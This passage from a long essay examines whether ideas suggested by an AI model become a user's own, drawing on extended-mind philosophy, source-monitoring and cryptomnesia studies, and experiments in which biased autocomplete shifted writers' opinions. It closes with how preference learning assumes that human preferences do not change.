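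Hernández-Orallo and Vold avoid the dilemma by not requiring automatic endorsement. Their translator checks constantly and still counts as extended. But a careless translator can also have an AI extender, so an alignment researcher can't tell from the label whether a person's requests reflect thought. The label may still be useful for other purposes, such as deciding whether a candidate should be allowed the tool in an exam.

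Midtended cognition has a similar gap. Its definition requires the person to adopt what the system contributes, and Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo list several reasons why people do this. The suggestion may be close to what they would have said anyway or feel comfortably familiar. They may also adopt it out of trust, laziness or fear that their own work would be worse. Adoption for these last three reasons is very close to automatic endorsement, so requiring adoption is a weak safeguard.

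The remaining option is to require past conscious endorsement, so that an assistant's suggestion becomes part of Maya's mind only once she has considered and approved it. This brings her judgment back, but it also leads to Rupert's objection, because if her own judgment decides what becomes part of her mind, the assistant looks like something she uses. The requirement also assumes that considering an idea is enough to make it hers, which is doubtful if the assistant influenced how she considered it.

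### Consent on either view

Suppose that the extended view is true, and that Maya relies on her assistant so constantly and trustingly that it counts as part of her mind. Her consent is then odd, because permission normally passes between two parties. When the assistant asks whether to send the resignation, its question is more like a second thought of hers than a request for permission. It also becomes easier to say that nobody else controls her, since the suggestion to go freelance came from part of her. But a separate company can alter that part. Clark and Chalmers thought that interfering with such a part might be like interfering with the person. If so, the company has unusual duties towards her.

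A wish also doesn't gain authority just by being in someone's mind. People have habits, cravings and slogans from old advertisements in their heads, and a good friend doesn't treat each of these as what the person wants. On the extended view, the assistant's suggestions are in Maya's mind too, and someone still has to ask which of them she endorses. And if the assistant helped produce her request, it can't treat her agreement with its suggestion as independent support for it, just as Otto can't confirm the museum's address by rereading his notebook.

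Suppose instead that the embedded view is true and the assistant is not part of Maya's mind. Consent then takes its usual form, in which one party asks and the other permits. The suggestion was an outside influence, and the usual questions are whether anyone lied to her, pressured her or controlled her. In the story nobody did, so her "yes" may well be valid, as the sceptic said. The problem of evidence is the same as before, because her request still began partly as the assistant's output.

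The two views disagree about what counts as part of Maya's mind, but the request came from the same place on both. On either view, it matters more whether she can still tell which parts of the plan the assistant supplied. If she can, she can go back and question them.

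## How people lose track of which ideas came from an assistant

Maya may remember the evening of the suggestion perfectly well, but she has forgotten who thought of her plan. Psychologists have studied this kind of forgetting since the late 1980s, at first in people who borrowed ideas from one another, and a few have now tested it with chatbots.

### How people judge where a memory came from

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) set out what became the standard account, the source monitoring framework. In this framework, people infer where an idea came from using other things they remember, because the memory itself doesn't record its origin. They usually do this so quickly that it feels like simply knowing. Remembering an idea is therefore separate from remembering its source, which is generally harder. An encyclopedia entry, also titled *Source Monitoring*, gives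 the example of someone deciding whether they took their medication or only thought about taking it.

To work out where an idea came from, people draw on perceptual details, such as the sound of a voice or the look of a page. They also use their memory of when and where they came across the idea, how they felt at the time, and any mental effort they put in. Someone who thought up a name for the cat may remember rejecting four others, while someone who got the name from a neighbour may remember the neighbour's kitchen.

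When these traces are too faint or too similar to show where an idea came from, people rely on rougher signs. They may take an idea to be their own just because it seems familiar or comes to mind easily. This shortcut often works, since people's own ideas usually do come to them easily, but it fails when something else has made the idea come to mind easily.

Some conditions make people more likely to mistake the source of an idea. Huang and Shanks (2021), in *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*, note that paying poor attention when first encountering something harms memory of its source more than memory of the thing itself. They add that people confuse sources more when the sources look alike or deal with similar things. Checking a source also takes effort, and people may skip it when the idea itself is hard to remember.

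The framework is loose enough to accommodate both claiming a friend's idea and crediting a friend with one's own, so it predicts little until an experiment shows which traces people are relying on. Even so, *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (Gingerich and Sullivan, 2013) reviewed two decades of research on people who claim others' ideas and judged the framework the most plausible explanation.

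### Claiming someone else's idea

Unconscious plagiarism, or cryptomnesia, happens when someone presents another person's idea as their own without realising it. In 1989 Alan Brown and Dana Murphy devised what is still the usual way of producing it in a laboratory. Members of a group take turns suggesting answers to a problem. Later, each member tries to recall only their own answers, and then to think of new ones that nobody gave. Brown and Murphy found that people listed other members' answers as their own in the first task and offered old answers as new ones in the second.

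This can also happen when the other party is a computer. In Marsh and Bower's *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles, and afterwards they plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had. But the puzzles were a different kind of task from Brown and Murphy's, so the computer may not have caused the increase.

Landau and Marsh (1997), in *Monitoring Source in an Unconscious Plagiarism Paradigm*, also used a puzzle task. Zindulka and colleagues, who tested people's memory of their work with a chatbot, cite these results as evidence of a paradox. People normally remember what they produced themselves better than what they only read or heard. But if their own material closely resembles the other party's, having produced some of it can make the two harder to tell apart.

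These experiments don't test what happens when people go on thinking about an idea, as they do with most ideas outside a laboratory. *Elaboration inflation* (Stark and Perfect, 2006) adapted Brown and Murphy's method to study this, and *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* (Perfect and Stark, 2012) describes the results of the whole series. Picturing someone else's idea did not make people more likely to claim it later as their own. But people claimed ideas they had thought of ways to improve about three times as often as ideas they had left alone, and up to thirteen times as often if they had improved them twice. Paying people to avoid the mistake did not remove the effect, and a longer delay made it larger.

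For the 2012 paper, students in groups of four suggested unusual uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button. They then wrote down improvements to some of the ideas, pictured others and did nothing with the rest. A week later they tried to list their own ideas, with instructions not to guess. On average, students wrongly listed about 1.4 of other people's ideas as their own from each set they had improved, and about 0.3 from the set they had left alone. When a similar group thought up ways to improve student life and the city centre, the averages were 1.6 and 0.6. Fewer than thirty students completed each experiment and the counts are low, but the pattern matches the earlier studies.

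Perfect and Stark also tested three obvious explanations and found little support for them. Improved ideas contain more detail, but people who pictured ideas that someone else had already improved did not claim them any more often. Telling participants that judges had rated certain ideas highly made no difference to how often they listed those ideas as their own, which suggests that people don't claim improved ideas just because they seem better. The 2012 experiments tested whether people claim ideas because they have fitted them to their own lives. Students designed some improvements to suit themselves and others to suit a person over 65, and they claimed both kinds of ideas about equally often.

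Thinking of ways to improve an idea is much like coming up with one, so people remember a similar effort. They later take that memory as a sign that the idea was theirs.

Maya's month of planning fits this closely. The sceptic may well be right that such work makes the plan hers, but the same kind of work makes people forget that someone else had the idea. So the more Maya has made the plan her own, the less anyone should rely on her memory of who started it.

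People also mistakenly credit their own ideas to others. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, point out that Brown and Murphy's method misses this error because participants never have to recall their partner's ideas. When Hollins and colleagues added that task, people listed their own ideas as their partner's more often than they listed their partner's ideas as their own. Related experiments show that when people wrongly think they have come across something before, they tend to credit it to someone else, which researchers call the "it-had-to-be-you" effect.

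Improving an idea can reverse this pattern. Hollins and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment in which people worked with a partner and then improved half of the ideas. They credited their own unimproved ideas to their partner more often than they claimed their partner's, but did the opposite with the improved ideas. Maya's mistake is therefore the more likely one for someone who has spent a month developing another's suggestion, though not for people who borrow ideas in general.

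### Why an assistant's ideas are hard to trace

An assistant's suggestion usually appears as text, on the same screen as the user's own messages and in much the same type, without the voice and face that come with a friend's suggestion. If Maya pastes it into her notes, the border around the reply disappears too. Macrae, Bodenhausen and Calvini (1999), in *Contexts of Cryptomnesia*, found that perceptual similarity between sources affected how often people took others' responses for their own. Zindulka and colleagues cite evidence that, even before chatbots, programmers often credited themselves with code they had copied from elsewhere.

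Context also does less to help people remember where an idea came from. People remember that a colleague made a remark in the lift partly because they are seldom in the lift with that colleague. Someone who uses an assistant all day has most of these exchanges at the same desk, between other tasks, and often has ideas of their own during the same conversation. Macrae and colleagues found that distraction and the setting in which people later tried to remember also mattered. Someone who consults an assistant while answering email, then recalls the advice weeks later in a meeting, is therefore poorly placed to remember its source.

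Memories of mental effort are probably the most misleading. A user might describe a problem, reject two answers, ask for a third and rewrite it. The memory of doing this work is hard to distinguish from the memory of having thought of the answer. A user who copies a reply unchanged has fewer such memories, and so is more likely to remember that it came from the assistant. Careful use therefore makes an idea's source harder to remember, but the careful user has examined the idea, which matters much more.

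People also judge whether an idea was their own by asking if it is the sort of thing they would have thought of. This is a sensible check on a stranger's idea, but it works badly when an assistant can draw on the user's notes and earlier conversations and phrases its replies to suit the user. Maya's assistant had details of her hours and her job, so a suggestion based on them would sound like something she might have come up with.

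Her feelings might help her more, as she may remember the evening because it was bad. But she was angry about her hours, so even a vivid memory of that anger would not necessarily tell her whether she or the assistant first mentioned freelancing.

Zindulka and colleagues add that language models produce very fluent text, and that people can take the ease of reading something as a sign that they produced it. I find this less convincing than the rest, because many people now treat smooth prose as a sign of AI. In the researchers' experiment, participants who had forgotten who wrote a sentence were also more likely to guess that the chatbot had.

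### A test after one week

In that experiment, the most direct test so far, 184 participants each worked on eight problems, such as how to share out the work on a group essay. They used a chatbot for half of their short ideas and half of the sentences explaining them, so the chatbot helped with only the idea, only the sentence, both or neither.

In Zindulka and colleagues' study, when the chatbot was available, participants had to copy text from it and could use the keyboard only to delete. When it was unavailable, the software locked the chat and blocked pasting. So an idea "with AI" consisted of words the chatbot had produced, although the participant had asked for them and chosen which to keep.

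About a week later, participants read 60 sentences, 40 from their own session and 20 new to them. If they recognised a sentence, they said whether they had come up with the idea on their own or with AI support. They then answered the same question about the wording, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Only 18 people had guessed beforehand that the researchers would test their memory of the ideas, so few are likely to have kept notes. The table gives the researchers' estimates for the four combinations.

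| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea's source | Confidence about the idea's source | Correct about the sentence's source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Person alone | 92.4% | 85.2 | 91.5% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 78.9 | 89.2% |
| Person alone | With AI | 64.0% | 80.3 | 80.0% |
| With AI | Person alone | 37.7% | 80.0 | 79.0% |

The bottom row resembles Maya's case. People in this condition called about 62% of the chatbot's ideas their own. With two possible answers, random guessing would have been wrong only half the time, so something besides forgetting led them to the wrong answer.

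The sentences seem to explain much of this. If we convert the figures into how often people called an idea their own, they did so 92% of the time when they had produced both the idea and the sentence, 62% when the chatbot had supplied only the idea, 64% when it had supplied only the sentence, and 21% when it had supplied both. Their answers about the idea therefore depended almost as much on who had written the sentence as on who had supplied the idea.

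The design of the test may partly explain this. Participants saw the sentences again but not the short ideas, so someone who recognised their own sentence could easily infer that the idea behind it was theirs too. A test that showed the original keywords might have produced fewer errors. But people outside a laboratory are in much the same position. Maya remembers a plan in her own words, with her own clients in it, rather than the assistant's original suggestion.

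It is also somewhat unclear what counts as an error. In one example, the chatbot suggested "Resilient Infrastructure" as a way to adapt to extreme weather, and the participant wrote about tough buildings, roads and utilities that withstand floods and heatwaves and speed recovery. If that participant later said the underlying idea was their own, Zindulka and colleagues would mark the answer wrong, even though much of the content was the participant's and the chatbot had contributed only two rather vague words. Some of the 62% may be people claiming credit they partly deserved.

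When people had put the chatbot's ideas into their own words, they were almost as confident in their wrong answers about the source as in their right ones. Their confidence averaged 80 out of 100 and was less than one point higher when they were right. For ideas and sentences they had produced alone, the difference was more than ten points. Participants also overestimated how many ideas they had attributed correctly, by about 12% on average, and their estimates had little relation to their actual accuracy.

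Some of the same researchers have found a similar problem with people's judgments of their own performance. Dolan (2025) reports in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* that 246 people used ChatGPT on 20 logic questions from a law school entrance test. On average, they thought they had answered about 17 correctly, but they had answered about 13 correctly. In a follow-up experiment, a bonus for accurate estimates did not correct the error. Estimating a score differs from remembering where an idea came from, but people were overconfident in both cases.

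These results weaken the case for the simplest remedy, which is for the assistant to ask users whether an idea was theirs. If it asked Maya whether freelancing had been her idea, she would probably say yes and mean it, but her certainty would be little evidence that she was right. A record made at the time would be more reliable. Unlike the participants, who had no access to their chat logs, Maya could scroll back through hers, though she might have no reason to think she needed to.

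The experiment has other limits. Participants did everything in one sitting, on problems that Zindulka and colleagues had chosen to avoid stirring up emotion. The researchers also did not include a human partner for comparison, so their results show that people lose track of a chatbot's ideas, but not that they do so more readily than with a friend's. Given Perfect and Stark's findings, I would expect people to lose track of a friend's ideas too once someone had rewritten them. The sceptic's comparison with borrowed ideas therefore still holds, at least for memory.

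### What the memory model adds

A correct answer can come from memory or from a lucky guess. To separate the two, Zindulka and colleagues fitted a model that treats each answer as the result of a few hidden steps. A person first either recognises the sentence or doesn't. If they recognise it, they remember its source with probability *s*. If they don't remember the source, they guess "AI" with probability *b*.

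For ideas, the estimates were *s* = 0.39 and *b* = 0.43. So after recognising a sentence, people truly remembered where its idea came from only about two times in five. To claim one of the chatbot's ideas, a person has to forget the source and then guess "my own", and the probability of both is:

(1 − *s*)(1 − *b*) = 0.61 × 0.57 ≈ 0.35

To give one of their own ideas to the chatbot, they have to forget the source and guess "AI":

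(1 − *s*)*b* = 0.61 × 0.43 ≈ 0.26

On these figures, people would claim about a third of the chatbot's ideas as their own and credit the chatbot with about a quarter of theirs. The difference comes entirely from their tendency to guess that an idea was their own. If they guessed evenly, both errors would occur about 30% of the time, so most of the confusion would remain.

With sentences, people remembered the source more often than with ideas (*s* = 0.62), and when they forgot it they tended to guess "AI" (*b* = 0.60), so the lean toward claiming credit isn't general. The same calculation gives a probability of about 0.15 for claiming a sentence the chatbot wrote and about 0.23 for attributing one's own sentence to the chatbot. Vanity would not explain well why people take too much credit for ideas but too little for prose. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that an idea without its original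 wording is like a thought, and so seems to come from oneself, while a polished sentence looks like something a chatbot would write. When the researchers asked participants how they had decided, more than half mentioned style as a clue.

For each person, the model uses one probability of remembering an idea's source and one tendency in guessing, whoever wrote the sentence. But the table shows that people claimed 62% of the chatbot's ideas when they had written the sentence themselves. If they had remembered no sources at all and guessed at the model's average rate, they would have claimed only 57%, so they must have guessed "my own" more often for those ideas than the average suggests. The figure of 0.35 therefore understates the risk for someone who develops an assistant's suggestion and overstates it for someone who lets the assistant write everything. The researchers' checks also showed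 that the model missed some of the variation between individual items, and they advise reading its figures as summaries of average behaviour.

### Whether people notice AI authorship at all

People can't remember a source they never noticed. In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers notice that information came from an AI when nobody tells them to. They asked 101 German speakers to imagine preparing for a pub quiz and showed them 84 trivia statements on mock-ups of six websites. Three sites carried AI-written material, like a chatbot's, and three carried human-written material, like an online encyclopedia's. In an unannounced test, participants then said which site each statement had come from.

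The method relies on which wrong answers people give. Suppose someone read a fact about volleyball on ChatGPT's site and has forgotten which site. If they still remember that an AI wrote it, they may wrongly answer "Gemini", but not "Wikipedia". Readers who register that an AI wrote a text should therefore confuse AI sites mainly with one another.

The estimated probability that participants remembered a statement came from an AI site, without remembering which one, was zero, compared with 0.12 for human-written sites. But participants also had almost no memory of the individual websites, so they may have ignored sources altogether, as people preparing for a quiz reasonably might. They were also reading trivia, not working on their own ideas. Metzger and colleagues plan a follow-up that makes the sources more prominent. Until then, the result only weakly suggests that labeling a source "AI"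 isn't enough to make people remember it. Maya had better reason to notice the source, since she had started the conversation.

### Knowing the source and signing anyway

People also put their names to an assistant's work for reasons other than forgetting. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), Draxler, Werner and colleagues studied this in 2022 with GPT-3, a now very old language model. They asked 30 people to produce postcards from New York and post them on a blog. Participants wrote one postcard themselves, and for the others they edited an AI's draft, chose among three drafts or accepted the one they were given. Participants then marked on a scale whether each text should belong to them or to the AI.

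Most participants thought the AI's texts should belong to the AI. Yet 23 or 24 of the 30, depending on how they had produced the card, left the AI out when they filled in the author's name. Draxler and colleagues called this the ghostwriter effect. Maya's mistake is almost the opposite, because she feels that the plan is hers and has forgotten where it came from. The participants knew that an AI had written the postcard and felt little ownership of it, but they signed it anyway.

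The form seems to have mattered a lot. In a second study, 96 people picked authors from a list that included the AI, and 71 named it. The list was not the only change, but if the option alone could make so much difference, most people in the earlier study were probably not hiding anything. Postcards also traditionally carry the sender's name, and some participants compared the AI to a tool such as a word processor, which nobody credits.

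Half of the participants in the first study got postcards from a version of the model trained on their own writing. These postcards were measurably closer to their style, but Draxler and colleagues found no sign that this made participants feel more ownership. If the result holds for current models, an assistant's writing in Maya's voice won't by itself make her feel that she wrote the letter. It might still make her more likely to think so a year later, when style is one of the few clues she has left about who wrote it. Draxler and colleagues tested memory after two days but left those results out of the main paper.

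In the second study, participants also received a postcard supposedly written by a person called Sasha. All the postcards came from the same pool of AI-written texts, but people felt slightly more ownership of a postcard when they believed an AI had written it. They also credited Sasha a little more often than they credited the AI, 79 times out of 96. People seem to feel that another person has more of a claim to a text than a machine does. They might therefore absorb an assistant's ideas more easily than a friend's, though the difference was small and concerned postcards they had received only a few minutes earlier.

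### When a text feels like one's own

More recent research on felt ownership mostly concerns writing. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), which calls the feeling "psychological ownership", treats its loss as a problem for designers. On this view, the time a writing tool saves may not make up for leaving people feeling detached from their texts.

Most of the findings link people's sense of ownership to how much they contributed. The title of *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) alludes to the idea that home bakers like a cake mix better if they have to add something themselves. The paper reviews experiments in which people felt less ownership the less they wrote. Help with ideas also lowered ownership. Suggestions of whole paragraphs could improve the writing but made it feel less like the writer's own. In a two-week diary study of young professionals who used ChatGPT, ownership depended on how central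 people felt their own contribution had been.

Small changes to a tool can make people feel more ownership of what they write with it. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes earlier work in which people felt more ownership of AI-written stories when they had written longer instructions, and more ownership of a text when they worked an AI's suggestions into it by hand. *AnchoredAI* (2025) found that writers felt more ownership when a system attached its comments to particular passages.

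Writers welcome this sense of ownership, and it is often well founded, since a person who writes a long prompt has usually supplied more of the story. But inserting a suggestion by hand doesn't change who thought of it. The sense of ownership appears to follow effort and control, which also mislead people about where ideas came from. A provider that wanted users to feel like authors could give them more to do without having them contribute more of the ideas. Their sense of ownership would then reflect the product's design, so the provider couldn't treat it as proof that the resulting wishes were theirs.

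People mostly feel less ownership of work as the AI contributes more to it, so Maya's feeling that the plan is hers probably comes from her month of work on it.

### Remembering later and experiencing it at the time

When people say that an assistant has become part of someone's thinking, they may mean that its output seems like the person's own thought at the moment it appears, which is more than misremembering its source later. Zindulka and colleagues did not test this. Their participants judged the source of an idea a week after copying it from a chat window, and nothing suggests that they took it for their own thought while copying it.

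In thought insertion, a symptom that doctors associate mainly with schizophrenia, people mistake some of their own thoughts for someone else's. They might say that a neighbour is thinking with their brain. The thought already seems alien when it arrives, so they don't search their memory for clues about its source. They usually accept that it is in their own head, and deny only that they are the one thinking it.

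Thought insertion shows that a person can have a thought without experiencing it as their own. Maya instead mistook an outside idea for her own, and she did so some time after encountering it. The true opposite of thought insertion would be a user who experiences an assistant's reply as their own thinking while reading it as it appears. Such a case would strongly support the claim that assistants become part of the self, at least in the user's experience.

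*Neural Correlates of Aberrant Salience and Source Monitoring in Schizophrenia*, a review of brain imaging research, reports that most of the relevant studies found reduced activity in part of the prefrontal cortex when patients with schizophrenia did source-monitoring tasks. But many of these tasks ask where a remembered word or event came from, so they give only indirect evidence about why a present thought seems alien, and even less evidence about healthy people who use chatbots.

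Research on ownership provides the closest evidence about the moment of use, because participants usually give their ratings soon after they finish writing. It mostly counts against the strong claim. People who had just received a postcard from GPT-3 did not generally think of it as theirs. Lack of effort may be part of the reason, since even a person's own ideas can seem to come from elsewhere when they arrive easily, as artists sometimes say of their best work. But Draxler and colleagues asked who the text *should* belong to, which is closer to asking who deserves it than asking what reading it was like.

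Tools that finish a sentence while someone is typing it are a more promising place to look for this confusion than complete texts. If the tool offers the three words that the writer was about to type, the writer may be unable to say, even a second later, whether those words came from the tool. This is close to the fine-grained exchange that Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call midtended. In an experiment, researchers could interrupt participants as they type and ask whether the last phrase was one they had in mind. Some of the phrases would need to be ones that participants could not have been about to write, since otherwise a "yes" might be true.

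If anyone had asked Maya on her first evening whose idea it was, though, she would almost certainly have said the assistant's.

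## How writing with an assistant changes opinions unnoticed

Even if Maya had remembered who suggested freelancing, the suggestion could still have changed what she wanted. The best evidence of such influence comes from autocomplete experiments, in which researchers slant the suggestions people see as they type toward one side of an issue and then ask for their opinions. These experiments deal with public questions such as the death penalty, so they are only indirect evidence about Maya's career choice.

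### An assistant that takes sides

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others used an assistant running on GPT-3, which suggested a continuation in grey text about a second and a half after they stopped typing, and they could accept it word by word. Hidden instructions made the model argue either that social media was good for society or that it was bad. When a writer argued strongly for the opposite side, GPT-3's suggestions tended to switch to that side, so the researchers inserted a further instruction just before the writer's latest sentence.

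People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue for it in their posts as people who wrote alone. This could be because accepting suggestions is easier than composing sentences. But in a survey after the task, 45% of them also said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. An assistant that criticised social media shifted opinion about as far in the other direction. Each shift was about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is usually considered small.

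Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% called the suggestions unbalanced when they matched the participant's own view, and 30% did when they contradicted it.

Jakesch and colleagues asked about participants' earlier opinions only at the end of the experiment, when the assistant had already affected their answers. They also didn't show anyone the same arguments without the autocomplete, so participants might have changed their opinions simply because they learned something new.

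### Two larger experiments

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) addressed both gaps in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education (Dolan, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 2026). Some wrote alone, and some received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all favouring the tests. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without autocomplete. Everyone then gave their opinion in a survey that included unrelated questions to disguise its purpose.

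People who had used the autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the control group on a five-point scale. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, 1 meant no, 3 meant not sure and 5 meant yes, so half a point is a quarter of the way from "not sure" to "yes". Reading the list had a weaker effect.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before they wrote. Each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Someone who typed "In my view" might see the suggestion that the death penalty should be illegal because the US Constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishment. Participants who saw slanted suggestions moved from their earlier positions towards the AI's,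 while the control group did not.

About three-quarters of the participants who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", Science News reports. Most also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments. They were in a poor position to judge, because that meant comparing their opinion with the one they would have held without the assistant. The researchers could estimate the assistant's influence only by comparing groups or checking what people had said weeks earlier.

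### Why the warnings may have failed

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote, and others immediately afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that "nothing helped". Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the result surprised the team, because similar warnings had worked against misinformation.

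One possible reason is that a general warning gives people little to act on. They learn from it that the assistant favors one side, but not how far their own opinions have already shifted. Someone who believes the suggestions had no effect will see nothing to correct. Checking for false statements may not help either, since a one-sided essay can consist entirely of true ones.

Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings need to appear alongside the suggestions. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested a similar approach with 669 British writers, using AI-written paragraphs about the writers' political opinions. Some writers had to acknowledge a pop-up warning before editing the AI's paragraph, and again before choosing between it and their own. One warning was that AI tends to make political opinions seem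 more extreme. None of the warnings reliably changed how often people edited the paragraph or preferred it. However, the study measured which text people accepted, not what they believed afterwards.

### What might cause the shift

The simplest explanation is that people read an argument they hadn't considered and find it convincing. But people who read the arguments in the fixed list, without autocomplete, changed their opinions less, so the arguments probably aren't the whole explanation. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the paper, likewise concludes that the added information does not fully explain the influence. The comparison is imperfect, though. People saw the list once, before they began, whereas the suggestions kept appearing while they were deciding what to say, so they may simply have paid more attention to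 the suggestions.

People may also come to believe what they have written. Psychologists explain this in two main ways. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people feel uncomfortable when their words and opinions conflict, so they change their opinions to fit. According to self-perception theory, people who are unsure what they think infer it from what they have said, as they would infer someone else's opinion. Williams-Ceci thinks the shift in opinions had something to do with people writing in more biased ways. But Dolan reports that it also occurred among the roughly 30% of participants in the first experiment who accepted none of the suggested words.

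These findings are compatible if suggestions affect the words people write themselves. For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people while showing them replays of their writing sessions, and reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. The interviewees described stopping to judge each suggestion before they had worked out their own ideas. One said that misinformation and hate speech would not have come to mind without the assistant. Others argued against suggestions they disagreed with, so they still wrote about the suggested topics.

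In the session logs, people who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 65% higher odds of writing something about it in their own words. Some of this association may arise because they had already started on the topic and autocomplete continued it. Bhat and colleagues accept that their work is not strictly causal. But they assigned assistants at random, and people given the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone.

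Someone could reject every suggested word, still write an essay on the suggested topics, and come to believe it. But the writing itself may make no difference. In what psychologists call biased scanning, the suggestions bring one side's points to mind, and those points are still the easiest to think of when the person takes the survey. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to separate biased scanning from dissonance or self-perception. Another experiment could show people the same suggestions while they copied out an unrelated text. If their opinions shifted just as much, writing about the issue would not be necessary for the shift.

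The remaining explanation is that people mistake a suggestion for their own thought. This source misattribution is common a week after working with a chatbot, but these participants answered the survey in the same session. Jakesch and colleagues did not ask them which arguments had come from the assistant. Participants' denial that it influenced them doesn't show misattribution, because someone can remember exactly what the assistant suggested and still believe it had no effect. Those who saw the suggestions but accepted none provide better evidence, because they probably knew at the time that the words were not theirs. Misattribution may add to the shift, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

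### How far the results reach

The researchers slanted these assistants on purpose. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the full sentences that GPT-3 suggested supported the intended side, and few products are likely to be so consistent on a contested question. Ordinary assistants also change what people say, but not always in the same direction. Röttger and colleagues had 1,501 people write about politics with and without standard versions of Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT. Readers rated the AI-assisted paragraphs about four points more extreme on a 100-point scale. The writers could edit these paragraphs but left them unchanged 77% of the time.

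By contrast, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that extensive use of an assistant led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on whether money leads to happiness. Both findings concern the text, and the writers' own opinions may not have changed with it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) uses a mathematical model to project how small biases in AI-edited posts could grow as people on a social network read and respond to one another.

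Suggestions also don't always influence writers. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a paper on gender bias in student writing, describes mixed results from earlier research. In an experiment by Baumler and Daumé III, people's stories kept their stereotypes even when the assistant suggested single words that went against them. A single word may be too little to redirect a story because it can't contain a whole argument, as a 24-word suggestion can.

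The main experiments also come from overlapping teams. Four of the six people who wrote the 2026 paper had worked on the 2023 one, and *Reactive Writers* reuses the 2023 data. A new study of writers' own opinions by an independent team would therefore add more than another analysis of the 2023 sessions.

Participants did these tasks online, with little at stake. Jakesch and colleagues paid them $1.50 for about six minutes' work. The assistant's slant was strongest in posts that people wrote quickly, and about half as strong in posts that took four to six minutes. People who write slowly may differ in other ways, but this result is some reason to expect less influence on someone who thinks as hard as Maya did.

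Nobody knows how long the shift lasts. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects, and Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their experiment was probably temporary. How quickly it fades may depend on its cause. If the suggestions only made some points easier to recall, other points should come back to mind over the following days. If people come to believe what they write, Maya's month of notes could have strengthened the effect of a single evening.

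### Knowing the source without being free of its influence

The clearest test of whether knowing the source protects people comes from reading, because researchers can tell readers who wrote a text. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and did not tell the rest who wrote it. On average, the messages moved opinion by almost ten points out of 100. About 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, yet the messages moved that group about as much as the others.

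The researchers designed the study to detect a three-point difference between the AI and human labels, so they could have missed a smaller one. They also described the AI as an expert, which may have offset any distrust. Older participants did respond less to the AI label than to the human one.

Other research is mixed on whether labeling arguments as AI-written makes them less persuasive. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they carried that label, but it also cites work that found little penalty. The findings may differ partly because of how persuasion was measured. Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of political messages don't necessarily match how much those messages change their views.

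Labels do work on pictures. *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in their implied claims by between a fifth and a quarter of a standard deviation. This makes sense, because a fake photograph of a flood is no evidence that there was a flood. Learning who wrote an argument about paying athletes, however, doesn't change how good the argument is.

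People who remember or have been told where an idea came from can still be influenced by it. To know whether they were, they would have to know what they would have thought without the idea, which they usually can't observe. Maya could write "the assistant's idea" at the top of her notes and still want to go freelance only because the assistant mentioned it.

An assistant's suggestions can each be sound and still be one-sided as a group, though, as the sceptic said, influence of this kind isn't always a fault. One person Bhat and colleagues interviewed had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted one suggested criticism after another because they "weren't wrong". Checking each suggestion did not put the planned benefits back into the text.

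Knowing the source can help if it prompts someone to look for what the source left out. In Maya's case, that might be a transfer or shorter hours in her current job.

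## Whether a request still shows what a person wants

When Maya asks an assistant for a resignation letter, it has to guess what she wants. She may have decided to quit, or she may want a draft she can keep unsent to make a bad week bearable. Developers train assistants to make such guesses, mostly assuming that people's choices come from wants the assistant did not help form.

### How assistants learn to read requests

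Much of this training uses preference learning, in which a program works backwards from people's choices to what they value. It gives each possible reply a score, *r*, and assumes that someone comparing replies A and B will choose A with this probability:

P(A over B) = exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B)))

The probability is one half if the scores are equal and about 88% if A scores two points higher. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the choices people made. The formula allows for careless choices, but it has no term for an assistant that changes what people value. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) object that existing alignment techniques model a person's preferences as a single reward function that never changes.

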